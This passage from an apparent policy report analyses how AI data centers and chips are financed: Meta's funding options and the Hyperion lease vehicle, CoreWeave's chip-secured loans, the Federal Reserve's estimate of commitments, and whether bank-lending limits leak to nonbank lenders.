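| Draw on cash and securities | $52 billion, once, if Meta keeps $30 billion in reserve | 70% |
| Sell shares | $60 billion, the sum for which Meta has already prepared | 81% |
| Slow building | Up to the whole amount | Up to 100% |

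If lenders refused them money, the big technology companies could make up little of it by cutting payments to shareholders. They could once have cut buybacks first, but Alphabet has now stopped its own too.

Meta's cash would cover most of the shortfall for one year, and so could a share sale. Alphabet has shown that the market can absorb a very large one. In June it announced a plan to raise $80 billion of equity and then increased it to $84.75 billion, by far the largest share sale ever, though the new shares were only 1.8% of its market value. Meta was worth less, about $1.5 trillion in June, so selling $60 billion of shares would dilute existing owners by about 4%. Rijo reports that Meta has already sold $37.5 billion. In October its board also approved a class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital, so the company can sell new shares to outsiders without Mark Zuckerberg losing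 control.

If Meta stopped its dividends, the shortfall would fall to $69 billion a year, and its cash and the $60 billion share sale would cover that for about 20 months. Growing revenue would extend this period, while payments of up to $18.6 billion under a legal settlement with US state attorneys general would shorten it. If Meta instead kept paying dividends, left its cash untouched, sold no shares and only slowed building, it could still invest about $126 billion a year. That is 37% below the assumed plan for 2027 but only 10% below the middle of its range for 2026. If lenders refused Meta all debt, its spending would therefore stop growing but would hardly fall below the current level.

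Whether the share sale would work depends largely on why the lenders refuse. If they have lost faith in AI, shareholders probably will have too, and the sale may fail or raise much less. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in a day after its third-quarter results. If a regulator has barred Meta from the bond market and investors are still optimistic, Meta could still be able to sell shares. A regulator would also have to announce most rules in advance, which would give Meta time to borrow first. Meta raised $15 billion and €9 billion within about a week in November.

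Oracle has much less room. S&P and Moody's rate it in the middle of the triple-B band with a negative outlook. Two downgrades would take it out of investment grade, and many funds could then no longer buy its bonds. It plans to raise $25 billion from shareholders this year, about 4% of its June market value. Since Oracle is one of OpenAI's main suppliers, regulation or credit conditions that constrained Oracle could also reduce OpenAI's computing.

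### How the Hyperion lease works

Meta also gets data centers without borrowing in its own name. In the Hyperion deal, which it announced in October 2025, Meta transferred the land and unfinished buildings to a special-purpose vehicle. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the vehicle, and Meta owns the other 20%.

The vehicle raised its $27 billion of debt by selling bonds privately to a small group of large investors. Pimco, a bond manager owned by the German insurer Allianz, bought the most. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's rating.

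This money pays for buildings, power and cooling, while Meta buys the chips itself. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a typical AI campus, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost. If Hyperion has the same split, its equipment will cost about $54 billion on top of the $27 billion for buildings, power and cooling, and the vehicle's lenders will have funded only a third of the campus.

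Meta starts paying rent when the buildings are ready. Assuming the bonds carry 6.5% interest and the vehicle repays them in equal payments over 20 years, the rent must cover about $2.5 billion a year in payments to the lenders, which is less than 2% of Meta's operating cash flow.

The first lease term is only four years, after which Meta can renew or leave. A four-year lease would be poor security for bonds that run for decades, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. For example, if Meta left after four years, when the agreed value of the campus was $25 billion and its market value was $15 billion, Meta would owe the vehicle $10 billion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the most Meta could owe under the guarantee at $28 billion.

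The right to leave is therefore worth less than it seems. Leaving costs Meta little if another company wants the campus, but if Meta leaves because demand for AI computing has collapsed, other tenants will be scarce and the guarantee will cost close to its maximum. Meta considers such a payment improbable and has recorded no liability for it, but it adds the guarantee to the rent when it calculates its maximum exposure.

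Chip makers give similar guarantees for much weaker tenants. In October, Blackstone and three banks announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Sees Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reports that if Anthropic defaults and the lenders sell the equipment, Broadcom makes up any shortfall below 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. If Anthropic owed $100 and the equipment sold for $60, Broadcom would pay $12.50. Unlike Meta, which would have to pay for a loss in value after its own decision to leave, Broadcom would be covering another company's default. Broadcom estimates that it could owe up to $43 billion once all the equipment is in place.

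### Banks, insurers and rating agencies

Banks earn fees for arranging these deals and lend part of the money. In the Anthropic transaction, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, which the vehicle must repay first. Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the roughly $18 billion in junior debt, which has no guarantee from Broadcom and pays more than 10%.

Insurers supply money through managers such as Pimco and Blackstone. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said in October that some of his insurance clients were considering selling a technology company's bonds and buying debt secured on equipment leased to the same company. The insurers would earn more and have a claim on the equipment if the company stopped paying rent. But they would still depend on the same company to pay, and a supervisor who counted only its bonds would record a fall in their exposure to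 it.

Rating agencies are private companies, but American insurance regulators rely on their ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond. The A+ on Hyperion's bonds depends on Meta's promises. If S&P had looked only at the resale value of the buildings in rural Louisiana, it would surely have chosen a lower rating, and insurers would have had to hold more capital against the bonds.

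The agencies also rate the tenant. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists high credit ratings among the things hyperscalers preserve through these arrangements. If S&P and Moody's treated every such lease as ordinary debt, leasing would lose one of its main advantages. In June, Oracle was the only one of the five hyperscalers with a negative outlook, so the agencies seem comfortable so far.

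### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments like these at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg reports that more than $1 trillion of this is leases that the companies have signed but not started. The other $2 trillion or more is residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it takes less.

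The Federal Reserve did not publish a full breakdown, so Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

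Most of the $3 trillion is for things the seven companies have agreed to rent or buy. Guarantees attract the most attention but make up only about 4% of the total, or about 7% including a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia signed in August for an Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant.

In his November speech, Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value" (quoted in Richter (2026)). It is nominal because the Federal Reserve did not discount future payments, and a maximum because it includes every guarantee at its cap. Nvidia, for example, pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or defaults, and its cap falls over 20 years. The guarantees would all cost their maximum only if a large part of the industry failed at once.

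The total also overlaps with investment forecasts, because chips that Alphabet has promised to buy count as capital spending when they arrive. Some of Alphabet's contracts are for content rather than data centers.

News reports describe the $3 trillion figure differently. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* (2026) includes debt in it. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) calls all of it "off-balance-sheet debt" and apparently reaches the $3.8 trillion in its headline by adding the $800 billion of debt on the companies' balance sheets.

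The Federal Reserve's figures exclude that debt. Mint (2026) lists the companies' debt for the second quarter separately from the leases, contracts and guarantees. The confusion probably comes from the Federal Reserve's chart, which shows all three side by side, and from Barr's use of the word "liabilities" for commitments that mostly do not yet appear as liabilities in the companies' accounts. The Federal Reserve also warns that its totals for debt and for other commitments are not directly comparable. Adding them combines money the companies have already borrowed with payments they may never have to make.

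The lease commitments still matter for financial regulation because other companies borrow against them. A data center developer with Microsoft as a tenant can get a construction loan that it could not get without the lease. The Federal Reserve expects that the largest technology companies may absorb some of the losses in a downturn, which would protect lenders but leave these companies more exposed than their balance sheets show.

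### Whether a rule on the lenders reaches the tenant

If American regulators barred insurers, banks and private funds from financing any new vehicle like Hyperion's, the rule would not apply to Meta, which is not a lender. Hyperion already has its money, but Meta would have to find another way to fund its next campus.

If that campus also needed $27 billion of buildings and took four years to build, Meta would need almost $7 billion a year, about 5% of its capital spending in 2026. It could easily borrow this in its own name or pay it from cash. Its reported debt would rise and its credit rating might suffer, but the rule would probably not delay the campus.

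The result changes if Meta plans several campuses and also can't sell bonds. Building five campuses at once would take about $34 billion a year, on top of the $69 billion a year that Meta would still be short in the earlier example after stopping its dividends. Meta's cash and the money from the share sale would then last about 13 months instead of 20. The rule on vehicles would therefore add pressure mainly when Meta was already having trouble borrowing in other ways.

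A milder rule might only make lenders hold more capital against these vehicles. They could respond by asking Meta for a larger guarantee, which would make the bonds safer. But American accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle in its own accounts if it directs the vehicle's main activities and bears a significant part of its losses. If the guarantee grew large enough to trigger that requirement, Meta would lose the accounting benefit but still get the data center.

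The effect of a lending limit also depends on whether it applies to each vehicle or to each tenant. Lenders to a project like Hyperion generally have no claim on its sponsor beyond the security in the contract, so each vehicle looks like a separate borrower. But separate projects can depend on the same few tenants, according to a November working paper by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su, described in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (2026). In the paper's model of a downturn, removing the knock-on effects of missed payments between key companies reduced private losses by roughly 30%. If a regulator limited how much a bank could lend to each vehicle, Meta could avoid the limit by setting up a new vehicle for each campus. A limit on all lending that depends on Meta's rent would prevent this, although Meta could still pay for the buildings itself.

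Anthropic, by contrast, could not have bought the equipment from its revenue. It expects to pay about $161 billion in rent on its Broadcom-related leases, before interest, which is more than three times its annualised revenue in May. If lenders had refused the $63 billion in October, Broadcom or another rich partner would have had to provide the money. A rule on the vehicle's lenders would therefore have reached Anthropic almost as directly as a rule on its own borrowing.

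## Companies that rent out chips and the private loans behind them

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, could pay for only a small part of its capital spending without outside money. It buys AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, installs them in data centers that it has so far leased from other companies, and rents them to AI laboratories, hyperscalers and businesses. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) forecast revenue of about $13 billion and capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year. Its adjusted EBITDA, a rough measure of cash earnings before interest and tax, was almost $2.3 billion for the quarter. After $846 million of net interest, that left $1.4 billion, which would be $5.6 billion over a full year, or about 15% of the forecast capital spending.

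The other 85% has to come from lenders, shareholders or customers who pay in advance. Lenders provide much of it because CoreWeave usually has a customer before it orders the chips. At the end of September it had signed contracts for $132.5 billion of future revenue, about ten times this year's total.

### How a chip-secured loan works

In March 2026, CoreWeave arranged its largest chip-secured loan of the year, for $8.5 billion. It is a delayed draw term loan, which the borrower can draw in stages and must repay by a fixed date. The terms are in CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on March 31.

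1. A customer signs a contract to rent computing from CoreWeave. The filing does not name the customer.
2. CoreWeave sets up a special-purpose vehicle, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, to borrow the money and buy the servers needed for that contract.
3. The vehicle draws the loan in stages until June 2027. It pays interest on what it has drawn and a fee of 0.5% a year on the rest.
4. The customer's rent covers the running costs, the interest and the repayments. The vehicle must repay everything by March 31, 2032.
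5. If the vehicle defaults, the lenders have a claim on substantially all its assets, including the chips, and on all the shares in the vehicle itself.

The floating interest rate is 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans backed by US government debt. Lenders could also choose a fixed rate of about 5.9%, according to CoreWeave (2026).

If the vehicle drew the full $8.5 billion at the fixed rate and repaid it in equal monthly payments from mid-2027, it would owe its lenders about $2.1 billion a year. The loan agreement requires the cash available for these payments to be at least 1.15 times the amount due, so the vehicle would need about $2.4 billion a year after running costs. If it earned only that minimum, that cash could fall by 13% before the vehicle could no longer make its payments.

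CoreWeave guarantees this loan only against specified "bad acts", so in most circumstances the lenders cannot ask the parent company for money and depend on the customer and the chips for repayment. The March loan nevertheless received ratings of A3 and A (low), the first investment-grade ratings for a loan of this type, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

A loan that CoreWeave arranged about six weeks later suggests that lenders valued a contract with a strong customer more than CoreWeave's own promise to pay. CoreWeave announced that it had raised $3.1 billion to serve two large customers without investment-grade ratings. The lenders got a full guarantee from the parent company and a higher minimum for cash, 1.35 times the payments due, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) of May 18. They still charged 2.25 percentage points more than the March lenders, a difference that would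 cost $191 million a year on an $8.5 billion loan.

### CoreWeave's other funding

CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The table shows some of its recent borrowing and one share sale.

| Funding | Amount | Cost | What investors rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip loan, third quarter of 2025 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4% | One vehicle's assets and a contract with OpenAI |
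| Chip loan, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25% | One vehicle's assets and one customer contract |
| Chip loan, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5% | One vehicle's assets, two contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| Chip loan, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5% | Chips and contracts that average three years |
| Unsecured bonds, April 2026 | $2.75 billion | 9.75% | CoreWeave's general ability to pay |
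| Convertible bonds, third quarter of 2026 | $4.2 billion | Interest, and possibly new shares | CoreWeave's ability to pay and its share price |
| Shares, January 2026 | $2 billion | Dilution of existing owners | CoreWeave's future profits |

The April bonds, whose terms Kirkland & Ellis (2026) announced, cost almost four percentage points more than the fixed-rate part of the March loan. Bondholders can recover money from a vehicle only after its own lenders have been paid. The difference in cost gives CoreWeave a strong reason to borrow against chips, but it still needs money at the parent company to cover whatever costs the vehicles' lenders won't fund.

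In April, an analyst encouraged by CoreWeave's March loan told Fortune (2026) that financing "should not be a bottleneck" for neoclouds. He expected more of them to obtain investment-grade loans. CoreWeave's May and August loans were both more expensive than the March loan. After the company's bond yields rose in the autumn, its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent at those yields through 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

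Whether new chips earn enough to justify such borrowing is disputed. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets that share prices will fall, puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%, well below every interest rate in the table. But much of that capital is in sites that earn nothing yet, and CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. New contracts may therefore be considerably more profitable than the average.

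### What happens if chips lose value quickly

The customer's rent repays the lenders, so the resale value of the chips matters to them only if the customer stops paying. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in his November speech that newer technology could quickly overtake the chips that make up most of a data center's cost.

Suppose a financing vehicle borrows $8.5 billion to help buy $10 billion of chips and repays $1.7 billion of the loan each year. In the slow case, the chips lose the same amount of value each year for six years. In the fast case, they lose 40% of their remaining value each year. All these figures are assumptions.

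| End of year | Loan still owed | Chip value, slow case | Value as share of loan | Chip value, fast case | Value as share of loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 123% | $6.0 billion | 88% |
| 2 | $5.1 billion | $6.7 billion | 131% | $3.6 billion | 71% |
| 3 | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | 147% | $2.2 billion | 64% |
| 4 | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 196% | $1.3 billion | 76% |

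If the customer failed after two years, lenders could recover everything in the slow case but would lose $1.5 billion, or 29% of what they were owed, in the fast case. Selling thousands of used chips at once would probably add to the loss.

Lenders who expected the fast case could protect themselves by lending less. To keep the loan below the chips' value at the end of every year, they could lend only about $5.4 billion against the same $10 billion of chips. CoreWeave would then have to provide $4.6 billion instead of $1.5 billion. With the same amount of its own money, it could buy only about a third as many chips. A change in what lenders believe about depreciation could therefore slow a neocloud much more than a moderate rise in interest rates would.

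CoreWeave's August loan depends more on the chips' future value because it runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three. CoreWeave (2026) and Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) both present this as evidence that lenders are confident in long-term demand. But the lenders charged 5.5 percentage points over SOFR, one point more than in May, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). If the borrower repays a fifth of the $2.6 billion each year, it will still owe about $1 billion after three years and will have to renew the contracts or find new customers to cover that debt.

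So far, old chips have held their value well. CoreWeave reported that rents for its Ampere and Hopper chips rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News. Nvidia introduced the Ampere design in 2020. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that capacity available in the near term was effectively sold out (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). CoreWeave has an interest in reporting high rents, but increases of this size are hard to reconcile with a 40% annual fall in value.

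Current chip rents are a weak guide to what lenders would recover after a default. Rents are high because computing is scarce, but customers are most likely to default when demand has fallen and computing is no longer scarce. Lenders would then have to sell the chips in a much worse market than today's.

### Which lenders are outside the regulatory perimeter

Private credit funds are outside the regulatory perimeter because no prudential supervisor sets their capital requirements or limits their lending. The same is true of CoreWeave, which also makes loans. In 2024 it agreed to lend up to $305 million at 13% interest to a company that provides one of CoreWeave's data centers, according to its quarterly report (CoreWeave, 2026).

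Many chip loans, however, come at least partly from supervised banks, so bank supervisors can reach some of this lending. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* lists ten banks in the loan for the OpenAI contract. Five are American, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, and the others are from Japan, France and Spain. Banks also arranged the March loan, though its anchor lender was Blackstone's credit and insurance business.

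Private credit funds also depend on supervised institutions for their own money. The Federal Reserve found that American banks had committed roughly $650 billion to private equity, private credit and business development companies at the end of 2025, up 17% in a year. Life insurers and pension funds also invest in private credit funds or lend alongside them.

Different authorities could act at each link, and most of them could affect only part of the money.

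| Source of money | Authority | What it could do | What it could not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that lends to a chip vehicle | American or foreign bank supervisor | Demand more capital or limit large loans | Lending by funds and insurers |
| Bank that lends to a credit fund | Bank supervisor | Make the fund's borrowing more expensive | Money from the fund's own investors |
| Business development company | SEC | Enforce the legal limit of about $2 of debt for each $1 of equity | Private funds, which have no such limit |
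| Private credit fund | SEC | Demand reports and act against fraud | How much the fund lends to neoclouds |
| Life insurer | State insurance department | Raise capital charges or restrict investments | Capital rules for a foreign reinsurer |
| Offshore reinsurer | Its home supervisor | Set its capital requirement | The American insurer's other investments |
| Private employers' pension fund | Department of Labor | Enforce prudence and diversification | Capital, because no such requirement exists |

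### Insurance capital charges and offshore reinsurance

American states set life insurers a basic capital charge of about $1 for every $100 of bonds rated A− and about $4.50 for every $100 rated BB, before adjustments for tax and diversification. If states applied the BB charge to a chip loan rated A−, an insurer would need about $3.50 more capital for every $100 it lent.

If shareholders expect a 12% return and other money costs 5%, as assumed earlier, this would add about 0.25 percentage points to the cost of the loan. Insurers usually hold more capital than the minimum. If an insurer held four times the minimum, the extra cost would be about one percentage point, or $83 million a year on an $8.5 billion loan. That is less than half the premium that CoreWeave's lenders charged in May for weaker customers. A higher capital charge would therefore probably raise CoreWeave's costs without stopping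 its best loans, though banning insurers from making such loans could have a much larger effect.

Insurers can also avoid part of a higher charge through reinsurance. An American life insurer pays a reinsurer, often in Bermuda, to take on some of its obligations to policyholders. The assets behind those policies may move to the reinsurer or stay in an account that the American insurer holds for it. Either way, the reinsurer bears much of the investment risk, and if it is in Bermuda, it follows Bermuda's capital rules. Apollo, for example, owns the American insurer Athene, which reinsures much of its business with related companies in Bermuda.

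States keep some influence when this happens. The American insurer remains responsible to its policyholders, and its state supervisor can review deals with related companies. The supervisor can also stop the insurer from reducing its reserves if the reinsurance does not meet the state's conditions. But a state that wanted to discourage chip loans would have to change its reinsurance rules as well as its capital charges, or persuade Bermuda to make a similar change.

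Pension funds would need a different measure. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, an advocacy proposal, suggests requiring the funds to sell securities whose collateral depends on data centers, giving fund managers stricter legal duties, or making the funds report their exposure. Reporting alone would not take any money away from neoclouds. Forced sales would mostly move existing securities to other investors, so they would affect neoclouds mainly when those companies tried to raise new money.

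### How Nvidia and the hyperscalers support neocloud borrowing

A neocloud with weak credit can borrow cheaply if a stronger company has promised payments that lenders can rely on, most commonly through a long contract to rent computing. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, according to LongYield, an investment newsletter. If a customer must pay whether or not it uses the chips, lenders are partly betting on that customer's credit.

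In 2025, CoreWeave announced a $6.3 billion agreement that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy certain computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. The agreement reduces the risk that new chips will earn nothing, and it helps Nvidia by making CoreWeave more willing to order them.

Large companies also often guarantee the collateral of weaker borrowers, according to Barr's speech as Richter quotes it. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's equipment is an example. In the fast depreciation case above, lenders would lose $1.5 billion if the customer failed after two years. If the chip maker had guaranteed that the chips would still be worth $5 billion, it would pay $1.4 billion of that loss and the lenders only $100 million. Lenders could then offer a larger loan even if they doubted that the chips would hold their value. But such a guarantee is least reliable when AI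 demand collapses, because the chip maker's own sales would fall too.

Equity has a similar effect. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each. If lenders provide $85 of every $100 spent on chips, Nvidia's $2 billion could support more than $11 billion of loans. The trading firm Jane Street, a CoreWeave customer, invested another $1 billion later in the year, according to CoreWeave.

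Advance payments from customers may become more important to CoreWeave than bank loans or private credit. The company expects to receive about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months, equal to almost a quarter of its capital spending this year. Gulf News reports that CoreWeave's chief executive expects prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. If that happens, rules on banks and private credit will affect CoreWeave less than its debt suggests. No prudential supervisor could order Nvidia or Microsoft to stop supporting it.

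### Frontier developers that rent from neoclouds

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on neoclouds, though neither relies on them for most of its computing. OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave up to about $22.4 billion, according to LongYield. Spread evenly over five years, the length of a typical CoreWeave contract, this is about $4.5 billion a year, or 9% of the $50 billion of computing OpenAI has committed to for 2026. CoreWeave's actual share may be higher, because OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, which rents from CoreWeave.

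Anthropic uses data centers through Fluidstack, another neocloud. But its largest known exposure to private lenders comes through vehicles that directly lease equipment to it, as in the $63 billion Broadcom deal.

Meta rents from CoreWeave too, but it could buy chips and lease buildings itself. Google and xAI mainly use their own data centers, so a fall in neocloud borrowing would have little direct effect on their training.

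A developer would not necessarily lose access to computing power if its neocloud ran out of money. The lenders have a claim on all the shares in a vehicle, so they can take it over without moving any servers. They would have good reason to keep the chips running, because the customer's rent repays the loan. The takeover might still cause interruptions if the vehicle depended on CoreWeave's staff and software.

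New capacity is more vulnerable. CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power at the end of September but was using about 1.7 gigawatts. If it could not borrow to fill the remaining sites, a hyperscaler might take over some of the leases and buy the chips instead. This could take months if a building was nearly ready, and longer for a new site. In August, CoreWeave expected its site in Indonesia to begin operating in about 18 months.

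OpenAI could ask Microsoft or Oracle for more computing, and Anthropic could ask Amazon or Google, but customers are already competing for these companies' scarce capacity. If CoreWeave delivered only half of the computing it owed OpenAI in a year, and OpenAI replaced none of the missing half, OpenAI would lose about 4.5% of its planned computing.

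## Whether limits on bank lending stop the lending or move it

Ten banks share the loan that CoreWeave took out for its OpenAI contract. If supervisors had discouraged the banks from lending, CoreWeave might have bought fewer chips, or it might have borrowed the same money from private credit funds at a higher price. Borrowing from the funds would be leakage, because a rule on banks does not cover the funds.

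Suppose a rule makes banks lend a neocloud $100 million less. Credit funds lend it an extra $40 million, it uses $15 million of its own cash, and it cuts its chip orders by $45 million. Leakage is 40%, so total credit falls by $60 million. The fraction that cannot be replaced, the last term in the formula for reach, is 45%. Someone who looked only at the banks' accounts would overestimate the effect, because they would see a drop of $100 million, more than double the drop in spending.

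### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

The closest American precedent dates from March 2013, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance on leveraged lending. Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt relative to their earnings, often because a private equity firm has bought them with borrowed money. Guidance describes what examiners consider sound practice, but it does not have the force of law.

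The agencies let each bank define leveraged loans for itself, but suggested several signs, including total debt above four times the borrower's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or senior debt above three times those earnings. They expected banks to limit their concentrations of such loans and to check that borrowers could reduce their debt to a sustainable level within a reasonable time. They also warned that total debt above six times earnings raised concerns in most industries.

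Banks were unsure how strictly examiners would apply this. In November 2014 the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions that clarified how they would judge heavily indebted borrowers, and bankers came to treat debt of six times earnings as a practical ceiling.

Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, tested the effect of both documents. They used a supervisory register of syndicated loans (loans shared by several lenders) and about 57,000 quarterly observations of individual lenders between late 2009 and autumn 2015. For each lender, they measured the share of new term lending that went to speculative-grade (relatively risky) borrowers. They controlled for interest rates, market volatility and investors' appetite for junk bonds, so that a general change in demand for risky loans would not look like an effect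 of the guidance.

The 2013 guidance did not measurably restrain banks, and the share of risky loans in their new term lending rose in the first quarter. In the year after the 2014 clarification, that share was about 27 percentage points below its average since the financial crisis. The share had been 71% at the average bank, so it fell by more than a third.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimates range from 27 to 40 points for foreign banks but only from 4 to 16 for American banks, and some of the American estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Europe's debt crisis may have made foreign banks more cautious at the same time, though the gap between the two groups mostly disappears among the 125 most active lenders. The measure also can't show what happened to borrowers, because a bank can reduce its share of risky loans by making more safe ones.

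### Where the loans went

*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2017), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares leveraged lending by the largest and most closely supervised banks with lending by other banks and by nonbanks before the guidance, after it and after the clarification. The largest banks cut their leveraged lending most, again only after the clarification, and some of the business moved to nonbanks. Nonbanks also borrowed more from banks afterwards, possibly to fund these loans.

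This borrowing is the revolving door in the title. If a credit fund takes over a $100 million loan and borrows $40 million of the money from a bank, bank lending falls by only $60 million and the company still gets its $100 million. The bank is safer than before, because the fund's investors bear the first $60 million of losses. That might satisfy a supervisor who wanted to protect banks, but not one who wanted the company to borrow less.

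Capital rules can move loans in the same way. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, tested this using unexpected details in the US version of Basel III, the international bank capital standard. They compared different lenders' holdings of the same loan at the same time, so a change in the borrower's demand could not explain the differences. Banks with less capital kept less of each loan and nonbanks took on more, especially when the loan carried a high capital requirement or capital was scarce.

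These American studies establish that lending moved, but they don't give a replacement rate that would fit the formula for reach. The best measured rate comes from Britain, where the Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) covers 1998 to 2007. It treats changes in the ratios as independent of how much each bank wanted to lend, because the regulator based its decisions mainly on banks' organisation, systems and reporting.

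Of the 277 banks in the sample, 173 were branches of foreign banks, which followed their home countries' capital rules. When the regulator raised capital requirements for the other banks, those banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more. The branches replaced about a third of the lost lending, so borrowers had to find the rest elsewhere or go without it.

The British figure is probably too low for AI companies because it covers only foreign branches and leaves out bonds, loans from abroad and lending by nonbanks. Aiyar and colleagues also point out that foreign lenders are poor substitutes for local ones when a loan depends on local knowledge, but that this matters less for very large international companies. For example, a lender in Tokyo can judge Oracle's ability to pay rent about as well as one in New York.

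### Why some limits have no effect

Aiyar and colleagues list two other conditions for a capital rule to restrain lending. Shareholders' money must cost a bank more than borrowed money, and the requirement must bind, meaning that the bank has to change its behaviour when the requirement changes. A bank with plenty of spare capital may not have to change its behaviour.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve ran a stress test to see whether 19 large bank holding companies could survive a recession. Calem and colleagues found that the tested banks' share of new jumbo mortgages, which are too large for the government-sponsored mortgage companies to buy, then fell by about 3.4 percentage points. The weakest banks cut back most. The tests from 2012 to 2014 used harsher scenarios but had no consistent effect, probably because the banks had built up capital in the meantime.

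American banks are now gaining spare capital. In his June speech *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, Barr (2026) said that changes made or proposed since early 2025 would lower the capital requirements of the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion. He voted against these changes. If a bank needs $10 of capital for every $100 it lends, $60 billion can support $600 billion of loans, which is more than the roughly $430 billion that AI borrowers other than hyperscalers are raising this year. A supervisor who raised the capital charge on AI loans alone would offset only a small part of this change.

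### How the guidance ended

The leveraged lending guidance also had a legal problem. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them. The agencies had never submitted the guidance, and in October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under that Act.

Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) describes a November 2025 letter in which members of the House Financial Services Committee said examiners had nevertheless kept enforcing the leveraged lending guidance. The members complained that the guidance had made bank credit harder to get and had been ineffective at managing the risks of highly leveraged loans. On December 5, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the 2013 guidance and the 2014 answers, according to the OCC's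 *Leveraged Lending* (2025). The Federal Reserve did not join them, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

The two agencies gave leakage as one of their reasons, saying that the guidance had contributed to a fall in banks' share of leveraged lending and a rise in that of unsupervised nonbanks, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). Their account is not neutral, because they were defending a decision to deregulate, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found eight years earlier.

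The OCC's November 2026 warning about AI loans, which Hill reported, looks weak given this history. A warning that only names risks resembles the 2013 guidance before the clarification, when banks barely reacted. The OCC could add numerical benchmarks and have examiners follow up on them. But the more precise and demanding the guidance, the harder it would be to deny that it was a rule, and Congress could vote down a rule.

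### How AI borrowers would fare under the 2013 benchmarks

If supervisors revived the 2013 benchmarks for AI loans, the effect would depend largely on which company's debt they measured. The table uses figures from CoreWeave's and Meta's recent results and from CoreWeave's March chip loan.

| Borrower | Debt | Yearly cash earnings | Debt as a multiple of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave as a whole | $46.9 billion | $9.2 billion, at the third-quarter rate | 5.1 |
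| The vehicle for the March chip loan | $8.5 billion, fully drawn | $2.4 billion, the minimum its lenders require | 3.5 |
| Meta | $109 billion of bonds | $131 billion of operating cash flow | 0.8 |

CoreWeave would count as leveraged, but its debt would stay below six times earnings. Its ratio of debt to earnings is also temporarily high because it borrows to buy chips before they bring in rent. The vehicle's total debt is less than four times its earnings, but all of it is senior, so it would exceed the lower threshold of three times earnings for senior debt. Rating agencies still rated its loan investment grade. Meta would be well below all of the benchmarks.

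Such guidance would therefore mainly affect loans to neocloud parent companies. CoreWeave already borrows heavily through vehicles, and stricter treatment of the parent would give it another reason to do so. Guidance on loan concentrations might fit data centers better. In 2006 supervisors warned banks about concentrations of commercial real estate loans, and later research cited by Calem and colleagues found that the warning significantly slowed such lending at the most affected banks. A similar warning about data centers could discourage a bank from lending to more of them, even if each borrower had little debt.

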